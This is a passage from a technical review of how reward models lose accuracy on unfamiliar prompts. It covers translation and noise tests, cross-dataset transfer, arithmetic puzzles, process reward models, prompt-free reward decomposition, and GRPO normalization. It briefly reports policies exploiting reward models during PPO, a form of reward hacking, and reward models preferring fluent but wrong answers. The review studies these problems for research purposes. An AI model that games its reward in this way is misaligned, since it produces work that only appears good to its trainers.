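Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, translating the answers lowered it by 6.6, and translating both lowered it by 7.9. The results were nearly the same across the three languages. LeVine and colleagues conclude that reward models are more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts.

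However, the row with translated prompts and English answers describes a situation that seldom arises in RL. A policy normally answers a French request in French, so the change in the answers' language is part of the prompt shift. The last row is therefore the better estimate of how much accuracy an English-trained reward model loses on French prompts. Some of its 7.9 points may come from the translation itself, since the original label may no longer be right if the translation program dropped a fact from the better summary.

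Calibration error measures the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own choice between two answers. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged this gap across the bins. Translating the prompts reduced the average gap slightly, while translating the answers increased it. If the reward model was overconfident in every bin, the figures imply an average confidence of about 87% on the English pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated answers. Unfamiliar prompts would then have lowered confidence more than accuracy, while unfamiliar answers would have barely lowered confidence.

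LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. At a 25% rate, "this relationship can be fixed" became "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". Accuracy again fell faster when the noise was in the answers than when it was in the prompts. Light noise in the answers left the reward model overconfident, but heavy noise lowered its confidence so much that it was better calibrated than on the clean text. Noise in the prompts had little effect on calibration. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% rate of noise. The 65.7% accuracy comes from the translated answers, although the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) attributes it to random word replacement.

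LeVine and colleagues warn that the labels may not hold when the summaries are very noisy. If three quarters of the words in two summaries are random, neither summary is better, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't show that the reward model failed. When the prompts were completely random, nobody could say which of two summaries was more faithful to the text, yet accuracy fell less than the researchers expected. Much of the reward model's accuracy must therefore have come from the summaries alone. Accuracy may have fallen only slightly on prompts translated into French because the reward model made little use of the prompt, rather than because it understood the French.

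*RMGAP* (2026) directly tests whether larger reward models use the prompt. Each test item has four answers in different styles. A language model wrote a prompt to suit each answer, so the right choice changes with the prompt while the answers stay the same. A reward model that ignored the prompt would get 50% of pairs right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.0%, with 73.1% on chat and 65.9% on reasoning, so it does use the prompt. Some of its errors may come from prompts that do not clearly call for one style. The benchmark does not compare its prompts with Skywork's training prompts, so it doesn't measure prompt shift.

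### From one preference collection to another

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, kept the task the same but changed the subject of the prompts, which translation does not do. They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same annotators had labelled both sets, so the labelling rule is unlikely to have differed between them.

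Lin and colleagues compared two types of reward model. An explicit reward model has an output layer that produces the score. An implicit one is a policy trained with DPO, whose score for an answer is $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, so an answer scores highly if DPO made it more probable. The explicit models were more accurate on the news summaries. The accuracies are plotted but not listed, so the test is stronger evidence of which type transfers better than of how much accuracy is lost.

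Their larger experiment used six preference collections. They trained each model on one of three of these and tested it on the other five, using base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The accuracy of explicit reward models was 3.4 to 14.2 points lower on the other collections than on their own test set, averaging about 10 points lower. These drops reflect changes in answers, annotators and difficulty as well as in prompts. Models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements of assistant conversations, lost the least accuracy, but they had only about 71% on their own test set.

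Comparing different reward models on the same test set removes the effect of the test set's difficulty. The table compares the explicit 2-billion-parameter models this way, using accuracies from Lin and colleagues. Chatbot Arena is a collection of human votes between two chatbots' answers.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
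| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Training on a different collection lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points on UltraFeedback and by 12 to 16 points on HH-RLHF. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell by 7 points for the model trained on HH-RLHF and did not fall for the model trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from many sources, including conversations shared by chatbot users, and has about 15 times as many pairs as Chatbot Arena. Evidently, a large and varied labelled set can make up for not coming from the target source. Differences in labelling rules may account for part of the larger losses, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and people labelled the other two.

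On familiar data, explicit and implicit reward models were about equal, with Lin and colleagues reporting that the explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 95.2%. The paper's abstract gives a mean accuracy drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% for implicit models. These figures measure how far implicit models fell below explicit ones, and the accuracy lost from the shift to unfamiliar data is larger.

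Explicit reward models can lose their advantage over implicit ones when the subject changes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types on UltraFeedback from six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models had 75.2% accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set, 66.5% when GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated the answers, and 62.1% on mathematics and code. Implicit models had 64.6%, 60.2% and 72.0% on the same three tests. The main conclusions for explicit models also held for generative reward models that answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer is good.

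The implicit models were more accurate on subjects outside their training set than on their own test set, likely because a correct and an incorrect solution are easier to tell apart than two reasonable chat answers. If so, the comparisons differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, and the explicit models' loss of 13 points on mathematics and code could overstate or understate the effect of the shift.

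Razin and colleagues also trained explicit reward models only on mathematical solutions. These models were 97.1% accurate on new problems from the same collection but 50.5% accurate on chat and code, which is no better than guessing. The chat tests included in the second figure used the reworded and translated answers, and their labels reflected general quality rather than correctness, so all three kinds of shift were present.

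### Puzzles with exact labels

Arithmetic puzzles avoid the uncertainty about labels because a program can check the answers. In the (N, K)-puzzle, a model must combine N given numbers to reach the target K, as in making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a policy with 124 million parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers and various targets. They left out three-number puzzles with a target of 18 and four-number puzzles with a target of 27. They then sampled ten answers to each training puzzle, scored them with a program, and trained a reward model on the results.

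Best-of-5 selection tested the reward model by sampling five answers and keeping the one it scored highest. Accuracy was 60% on familiar puzzle types and 10.5% on the two new types. Most of this difference comes from the policy, which rarely solved the new types. The reward model's contribution is clear only when these results are compared with those for a single answer and for a perfect reward. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that the reward model achieved.

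| Puzzles | Single answer | Reward model's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types, best of 5 | 43.5% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 90% |
| New types, best of 5 | 8.8% | 10.5% | 14.4% | 30% |
| New types, best of 20 | 8.8% | 12.7% | 26.9% | 22% |

This experiment isolates prompt shift better than the others. The same policy wrote the answers for training and testing, so there was almost no response shift, and the program applied one rule throughout. The remaining confound is that the candidates for the new types included fewer correct answers, which makes selection harder even for a reward model of unchanged quality. The reward model was also tiny by current standards.

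Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO with the same reward model. The policy's accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, both on new puzzles and on familiar ones that matched the reward model's training prompts. They attribute the fall to the policy writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is a response shift.

### Reward models that transfer between languages

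Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, obtained more encouraging results than LeVine and colleagues. They trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to improve a policy in another, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. They tested this on summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three. In the most successful cases, human judges preferred the improved policy's answers to the original fine-tuned policy's answers more than 70% of the time.

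Over all 30 pairs of different languages in the summarization task, best-of-n selection won an average of 58.8% of comparisons, as judged by the language model PaLM-2-L, where 50% would mean no improvement. Reward models trained on machine-translated preferences in the target language gave 57.5%. Sometimes a foreign-language reward model did better than one trained on real preferences in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of its own language, such as favouring certain words, and that a policy writing in another language is less able to exploit them. Their direct evidence for this is slight, since a simple count of words explained 65% of the variation in scores when the languages matched and 63% when they did not.

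The accuracy of these reward models was much less impressive than the win rates. Across languages they were only modestly more accurate than simple baselines, and in dialogue some did worse than a rule based only on length. Accuracy also did not predict which source language would help most. For summarization, the rank correlation between accuracy and how much a source language helped was only about 0.1.

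The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. LeVine and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on translated text, while Wu and colleagues tested whether the remaining accuracy is enough to improve a policy. A reward model whose accuracy falls 8 points to 64% still picks the better of two answers more often than chance, and these small advantages add up over repeated selection. Wu and colleagues changed the language of prompts and answers together, so their experiments do not show which change mattered more. The languages were also relatively well resourced, and in most cases the policy had already been fine-tuned in the target language. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer on tasks where good answers depend on culture.

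### Larger reward models and language-model judges

Greater size does not ensure consistent accuracy. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, had 95.1% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test covering chat, reasoning and safety, but only 54.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a misleading style can hide which answer is factually right. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.1% and 49.3% on the same tests. Peng and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback in real user conversations, scored lower on RewardBench (86.0%) but much higher on the hard test (69.7%). The benchmarks do not control for each model's training prompts, and the hard test varies the style of the answers, so these results do not show how size affects the accuracy lost when prompts differ from those used in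 training.

Language-model judges have no labelled prompts of their own, but one can compare their accuracy on different kinds of prompt. Wu and colleagues measured how often two judges agreed with human raters in English and Spanish. On summaries, GPT-4 agreed 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish, while PaLM-2-L agreed 65% and 66% of the time. On dialogue, GPT-4 agreed 59% of the time in English and 60% in Spanish, while PaLM-2-L agreed 69% and 62% of the time. Neither judge was consistently worse in Spanish, and human raters agree with one another at similar rates.

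Judges differ far more on unusual reasoning tasks. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) asked language models to find the first invalid step in synthetic chains of symbolic reasoning. GPT-4o found it in 16% of cases and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. A judge's accuracy on everyday chat therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy on an unfamiliar task, and the choice of judge can affect accuracy more than the change of prompts does.

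### Process reward models outside mathematics

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Most are trained on mathematical problems, so problems in other subjects can test their coverage. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, which arise when a different model writes the solution. These correspond to prompt shift and response shift.

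Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write 16 solutions to each of about 150 college-level multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects. They compared a plain majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, with a vote that weights each solution by the lowest score the reward model gave any of its steps. A useful reward model should make the weighted vote more accurate than the plain one. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, the best public model in their comparison, raised accuracy in mathematics from 62.4% to 67.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. Over the other 13 subjects the gain was 0.7 points. It was 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, which both involve calculation, but only 0.35 in law and 0.2 in history.

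A small gain could mean only that the solutions left little room for improvement. A reward model that does better on the same subject would rule this out, and Zeng and colleagues trained one by adding labelled solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, while the mathematical model beat the same vote by 1.3. The reward model trained only on mathematics therefore missed much of the possible gain in law. However, the multi-subject model had the advantage of matched prompts, because its new training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

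The weak transfer may partly depend on the type of reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four types across 14 domains. Generative models that judged only the final outcome were the most robust and improved results in every domain, while generative models that judged each step were not competitive. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports better transfer after training a process reward model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the last, instead of whether the step is correct.

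Tests on harder mathematics are more difficult to interpret, because a fall in accuracy may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than their unfamiliarity. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports how well Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, finds errors in solutions. It scored 47.9 on the school problems of GSM8K, 29.5 on the competition problems of MATH, and about 24 on two sets of olympiad problems. The largest fall, 18 points, was between GSM8K and MATH, and Math-Shepherd's training problems came from both, so difficulty alone can produce a fall of this size.

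Some transfer occurs even between very different tasks. After training on 20,000 synthetic symbolic puzzles, the process reward model in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* improved from 4.1 to 19.2 on the same kind of mathematical error-finding test, which is a clear gain but still a low score.

Calibration results on unfamiliar problems differed from those in LeVine and colleagues' translation test. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) treated a process reward model's score as the probability that a given language model would go on to reach the right answer. To test this, they had the language model finish the solution many times and counted its successes. For five of the six language models, the calibration error was higher on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than on the more familiar MATH500 problems. In the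 worst case it rose from 0.11 to 0.51, mostly because the scores were far too high.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The confidence measure used by LeVine and colleagues depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so an error that raises both scores equally cancels out. Park and colleagues used the absolute score, which includes that error. The error matters for deciding how many solutions to sample, but it doesn't change the ranking of the solutions or the best policy in RL. The AIME problems are also much harder than those in MATH500, so unfamiliarity may not be the main cause of errors on them.

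### How large the loss is

LeVine and colleagues' translated prompts and Zhang and colleagues' puzzles come closest to isolating prompt shift, but their results differ greatly. Translation lowered accuracy by 2 points, while on new puzzle types the reward model's share of the possible gain fell from 90% to 30%. The two numbers are on different scales, but a difference between the tasks probably explains much of the contrast. A reader can often guess which of two summaries people preferred without seeing the original text, because one is clearer or more complete. But whether a line of arithmetic ending in 24 is correct depends on the target given in the prompt. Prompt shift should therefore reduce accuracy most where the right judgement depends on details of the prompt, as in technical questions and precise instructions. None of these experiments tested this directly by varying that dependence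 while holding the rest of the design fixed.

In practice, new prompts bring new answers, so the combined loss of accuracy matters more to a developer than the loss from either alone. The combined loss was about 8 points for a new language and ranged from 0 to 16 points for a new preference collection tested on the same pairs. The accuracy of reward models trained only on mathematics fell to chance on chat and code. The largest general reward models in experiments that controlled the training data had 8 billion parameters, so these ranges may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers can train.

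Noisy labels also make measured losses too small. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the reward model's own errors. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + (1-2q)\,a,$$

so every true loss shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$. Two annotators who err independently at this rate agree with probability $1-2q+2q^2$. For summaries, Wu and colleagues cite human agreement of 63% to 67%. Agreement of 65% implies that $q$ is about 0.23 and the factor about 0.55. If LeVine and colleagues' labels were equally noisy, their 2-point loss would correspond to a true loss of nearly 4 points, and their 8-point loss to about 14. This treats all disagreement as error, although some of it reflects real differences in taste.

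## Why reward models misjudge unfamiliar prompts

The density ratio measures how scarce labels were for a kind of prompt, but not why a reward model misjudges answers to it. A reward model can be accurate on its labelled prompts without having learned to score an answer in relation to its prompt. It may score the answer alone, or fail to use the part of a conversation that determines which answer is better. It may also have learned a standard that suits only the labelled prompts, or lack the knowledge needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

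### Scoring the answer alone

In most preference datasets, each pair of answers appears with only one prompt. Since no pair's winner changes with the prompt, a reward model can fit the labels using the answers alone. To test whether this happens, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, replaced the prompts in two training sets of QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, with other prompts from the same set. The score gaps between preferred and rejected answers stayed centred on their original values. If the model had accounted for relevance, the gaps should usually have become much smaller, because two answers to a cooking question are both useless replies to a tax question.

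Mao and colleagues split the score into a prompt-related reward and a prompt-free reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{rel}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y).$$

The prompt-free reward depends only on the answer. It can therefore determine which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, unlike the constant $c(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in the comparison.

For a pair of answers, let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between their scores under prompt $x$, and $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ the part of the gap that is prompt-free. Averaging $\Delta(x)$ over prompts seems the obvious way to find $\Delta_{\text{free}}$, but a few extreme prompts can dominate an average. In an example from Mao and colleagues, one answer leads by a million points on 0.1% of prompts and trails by one point on the rest. Its average lead is about 999 points, although it loses on nearly every prompt. They therefore average preference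 probabilities and choose the $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1,y_2}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}}\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ leaves a remainder that favours neither answer on average. In the example, $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ is about −1, which correctly favours the other answer. Mao and colleagues derive the condition from information theory by requiring that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the prompt-free one and otherwise be as informative as possible. The left-hand side falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without a second reward model.

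The average should give more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these two answers. A developer who has the model that wrote the answers can compute those weights from its probabilities. For other data, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. The estimate of $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ then depends on $p$. If $p$ is one half, and the gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and 0 under all others, the estimate is 1.5, even though the reward model has no preference without the right prompt. If the gap under the other prompts were 2, the estimate would be 2.5. The method is therefore better at ranking pairs by how much they depend on the prompt than at measuring that dependence.

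The training procedure only needs $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ to rank pairs. At each step, it computes $\Delta_{\text{free}}$, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, for a batch of pairs and updates the reward model only on those below a threshold. A clustering algorithm divides recent values into a low and a high group, and the threshold is a moving average of the boundary between them. Pairs above the threshold return to the pool to be tried again a limited number of times. A high value means the reward model already favours the preferred answer whatever the prompt, and more training on the pair could strengthen that tendency. A negative value means the model's general preference is for the wrong answer, which training on the pair can correct.

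Mao and colleagues first tested reprioritizing on data with known flaws. In one dataset, the preferred answer was the longer one 80% of the time, and reprioritizing raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. In another, they added copies of prompts with an instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible, and reversed the labels to match. Accuracy was 46.4% with ordinary training and 51.6% with reprioritized training, close to the 52.0% from training without the added copies. However, the procedure did this by prioritizing the original pairs, so the result does not show that the reward model learned to apply the length instruction.

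On 300,000 pairs from a public preference collection, RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter one. RRM, a rival method that adds deliberately mismatched prompts and answers to the training data, reached 77% and 70%. These are large gains, but RewardBench does not hold the answers fixed while changing the prompt, so some of the improvement may come from a weaker preference for length, which would also help on familiar prompts. Some prompt-free preferences are correct, since people value clear writing under almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues warn that real reward models may not divide neatly into a sum of prompt-free and prompt-related parts, and they do not use the prompt-related part by itself as a score.

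More recent work on such shortcuts focuses on surface features of the answer. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed, rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize its formatting, length or tone, and checks whether it then scores below the rejected answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the reward model's representation in two and uses only one part to compute the score, leaving the other to capture length and flattery. A reward model that scored only the answer's content could do well on the *DynaCF* test while ignoring the prompt.

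### Overlooking the relevant part of a conversation

A prompt is often a whole conversation, only some of which matters for judging the next answer. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts a reward model uses. The model was trained on HH-RLHF, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, and computes its score from the final token. The study measured that token's attention, the weights with which it draws on earlier tokens. Depending on the layer, 60% to 89% of the attention went to two markers, one that opens the sequence and one that separates the conversation from the answer. The conversation itself received 5% to 22% and the answer 6% to 20%.

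Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies too much on the answer. The attention figures alone only weakly support this, because the conversation's share was about as large as the answer's. The separating marker also comes after the conversation and can carry a summary of it, so attention to the marker may be indirect attention to the prompt. Dou and colleagues also report that the reward model attended more to the conversation in pairs it judged correctly. But the shares they plot add up to 100% within the conversation for both correct and incorrect pairs, so the plots show only how attention was distributed within the conversation.

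Dou and colleagues provide better evidence by removing progressively more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and measuring accuracy on the same pairs.

| Share of conversation removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The last tenth of a conversation usually contains the user's latest request, and Dou and colleagues found that relevant passages were concentrated near the end. The small loss when 90% of the prompt was removed therefore shows that the reward model could do without most of the history, as a person may often be able to do too. The result at 97% is more informative, because the reward model kept more than half of its lead over random guessing with almost no prompt left.

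They also edited prompts by hand. In one conversation, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and an answer about meal planning and balanced nutrition scored 3.06. When they changed the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, the same answer still scored 2.91. Bradley–Terry training does not make scores comparable across prompts, so the similar scores alone don't show that the reward model neglected the prompt. A score of 2.91 could be low for the edited prompt if better answers to it scored 5.

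A test on the public data set RPR avoids this problem by comparing two answers. Each item has one question, two answers and two scenarios, and the better answer under one scenario is the worse one under the other. The reward model correctly reversed its preference in 19% of cases and preferred the same answer under both scenarios in the other 81%. Preferring the same answer is right for one scenario and wrong for the other, so the model's accuracy over both scenarios was about 60%, compared with 50% for a reward model that ignored the scenario. Most of its errors on such items come from not responding to the prompt at all.

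Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, changes the training loss. They first split each long conversation into ten segments of equal length, and GPT-4o marks those that matter for judging the answers. One added loss term then rewards attention to the marked segments, and another penalizes attention concentrated on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four unfamiliar test sets rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Averaging the weights of several ordinary reward models gave 60.1%, so little of the gain is specific to attention.

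Policies trained with AttnRM improved more than those trained with the standard reward model. GPT-4o preferred the AttnRM policy's summaries in 62% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 29%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 38% and 22%, with the rest tied. Judging a summary's accuracy requires the source text, so a larger gain on summaries would be expected if the method made the reward model use the prompt more. On unfamiliar prompts, AttnRM won 65.1% of the comparisons that were not ties when GPT-4o marked the relevant segments, and 62.8% when the loss rewarded attention to the whole conversation. With about 100 prompts per test set, that difference could be due to chance.

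### When different prompts call for different standards

A reward model that reads the whole prompt can still misjudge answers if it learned the wrong standard for that kind of request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early case, involving the data collected for HH-RLHF at Anthropic. For one set, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

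Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one kind had accuracy on the other that was "significantly worse than chance", though the paper plots these accuracies without giving the numbers. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models must have learned a preference that the other data systematically reverses, such as a preference for detailed compliance over refusal.

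Covariate shift could produce this result by itself. Suppose all annotators follow the same rule of helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones, but the labelled set contains only ordinary requests. A reward model could learn that detailed compliance is always better and then score compliance above refusal for most of the dangerous requests. Adding labels for dangerous requests, collected under the same rule, would correct this error.

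In Bai and colleagues' data, the instructions changed along with the prompts. If workers compared a detailed plan for a bank robbery with a refusal, the plan would be the better answer under the helpfulness instruction and the refusal would be better under the harmlessness instruction. The same prompt and answers would then have opposite labels, so the labelling rule for dangerous requests shifted as well as the prompts. Collecting more labels under the helpfulness instruction would not solve the problem, even if the new prompts were all dangerous requests.

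Reweighting the old labels cannot correct for a changed instruction either. For any one prompt and pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the reward model reproduces the preference in the labels, whatever the example's weight. If 90% of annotators chose the first answer under the old instruction and only 20% would under the new one, fitting the old labels puts that answer 2.2 points ahead, while fitting new labels would put it 1.4 points behind. A larger weight makes the reward model fit the old preference more closely. The reward model can learn the new preference only from labels collected under the new instruction or from old labels corrected to match it.

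Bai and colleagues had both helpfulness and harmlessness labels and trained reward models on the two together. These models did well on both sets, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models in effect first classify a request and then apply the matching standard. They can do this because ordinary and provocative requests look different, so the annotators' instructions can be inferred from the prompt. Weighting also becomes useful once both kinds of label are present. Multiplying the harmlessness loss by 2 or 3 improved average accuracy over the two sets. Multiplying it by 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

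When the same request appears under both instructions, the reward model can only learn an average of the two preferences. With equal numbers of labels, preferences of 90% and 20% average to 55%, and multiplying the second group's loss by 10 lowers the average to 26%. To represent both preferences exactly, the reward model would need the instruction in its input.

A variety of tasks does not by itself cause this conflict. When Bai and colleagues added preferences between summaries to their dialogue data, large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Requests for summaries and requests for advice call for different standards, but those standards do not conflict on the same kind of prompt.

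The harmlessness data also had few good answers to dangerous requests in later turns, such as explanations of why a request was harmful, because workers continued each conversation with the more harmful reply. To fill this gap, a developer would need better answers to the existing prompts rather than new prompts.

### Judging without the necessary knowledge

Some prompts have a clear standard for a good answer, but the reward model cannot apply it. Bai and colleagues give the example of a question about how American presidential elections work. They compared a reply of "I don't know" with a fluent, detailed answer that gives the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. Their reward models strongly preferred the detailed answer. Response shift may have contributed, because the researchers wrote both answers themselves and the reward models had trained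 only on answers written by language models.

Annotators may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Most of the workers probably had little programming experience. Adding technical prompts to the labelled set would improve coverage as measured by the density ratio, but if annotators cannot tell which program works, the reward model will learn from their labels to recognize programs that look convincing.

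In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from math problems and left only the worked solution, to test what reward models measure instead of correctness. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. A single solution gave 64.4%, so most of the reward model's small benefit remained without the question. With four solutions to choose from, about half remained.

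Replacing the question with another or changing its numbers altered the scores more than removing it did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. The result is also partly explained by the fact that a worked solution usually restates the important facts, so deleting the question removes little information, while changing a number creates a contradiction that any careful grader should notice. The question evidently does affect the score when it is present. But checking consistency is easier than solving the problem, and it cannot expose an otherwise coherent solution that rests on a false theorem. Such errors are likely to matter most in fields the reward model has learned least about.

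One partial remedy is to have a language-model judge write its own answer to the problem before it evaluates a response, as the scoring instructions in *Libra* (2025) require. This can bring out knowledge that the judge would not otherwise use. It cannot help when the judge is unable to solve the problem, and a wrong answer of its own may even lead the judge to mark down a correct response.

### Why stable scores can hide wrong rankings

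A reward model that ignores prompts fails precisely when the better answer depends on the prompt. It appears almost immune to prompt shift because replacing the prompt barely changes its scores, but stable scores are accurate only if the correct ranking of answers is also stable.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by general quality and is right 75% of the time when the better-written answer is also the better reply. In a share $s$ of pairs, the prompt reverses the order, for example by asking for a bare result when the better-written answer is a full derivation. On those pairs the reward model is right only 25% of the time, so its overall accuracy is

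$$0.75(1-s) + 0.25s = 0.75 - 0.5s.$$

If the correct order of the answers is reversed for 5% of the labelled prompts, the reward model's accuracy on the labelled set is 72.5%. If it is reversed for 40% of the RL prompts, accuracy on the RL set falls to 55%, even though each answer gets the same score as before. The model's confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, so it also stays the same, and the new errors can't be identified from its output.

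A reward model that ignores prompts will therefore do well when a test translates or scrambles the prompt, which usually leaves the better answer unchanged, but badly on the RPR scenarios, which reverse which answer is better. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) built a similar test from closely related instructions and their answers. Reward models trained in the standard way did only slightly better on it than random guessing and far worse than people. A low loss on translated prompts is reassuring only if the same reward model also changes its preference when the prompt requires it.

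The same reasoning shows how ignoring the prompt can make one kind of shift behave like another. A reward model that sees only the answers can at best learn the preference averaged over prompts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1,y_2}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

Under covariate shift, this average changes even though the annotators' rule stays the same, which resembles a change in their preferences. Reweighting can restore the right average because the data contain the correct labels. But as with the single length parameter, it cannot give each prompt its own ranking.

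## Effects on the trained policy

Errors in the reward model affect the policy through training updates. For each prompt, the training algorithm makes the answers that the reward model ranks higher more probable and the others less probable. The size of the change depends on the algorithm, and some widely used algorithms make the change just as large when the scores barely differ as when they differ widely.

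### From a score to an update

PPO does not use the raw score. It first subtracts the score that the policy could expect on that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update: an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage less so. PPO takes the expected score from its value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group's mean. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the advantage of answer $i$ as

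$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division and uses $r_i - \bar r$.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes $c(x)$, the constant for each prompt that preferences leave undetermined. Errors in the constant therefore do no harm. Under PPO, the value model has to predict the constant. Ivison and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt and went through the prompts once, so their value model trained on only one answer to each. They initialized it from the reward model, which probably gave it similar errors in the constant and cancelled some of them. Any remaining error raises or lowers the probability of the sampled answer regardless of its quality. With only one answer per prompt, this effect doesn't average out as it would over many.

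### Full-sized updates from tiny score differences

Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.0011, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.0015 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

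*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, GRPO uses only the sign of the difference between their scores. The average benefit of an update then depends entirely on how often the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. If it scores the better answer higher 75% of the time, correct updates outnumber wrong ones by three to one. If its rankings are random, correct and wrong updates cancel on average, but each update is just as large.

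Normalization matters for uncovered prompts because a reward model that lacks relevant training data may give all the answers nearly the same score. Such a prompt would otherwise mostly waste computation, but normalization gives it as much influence as a prompt that the training data covers well.

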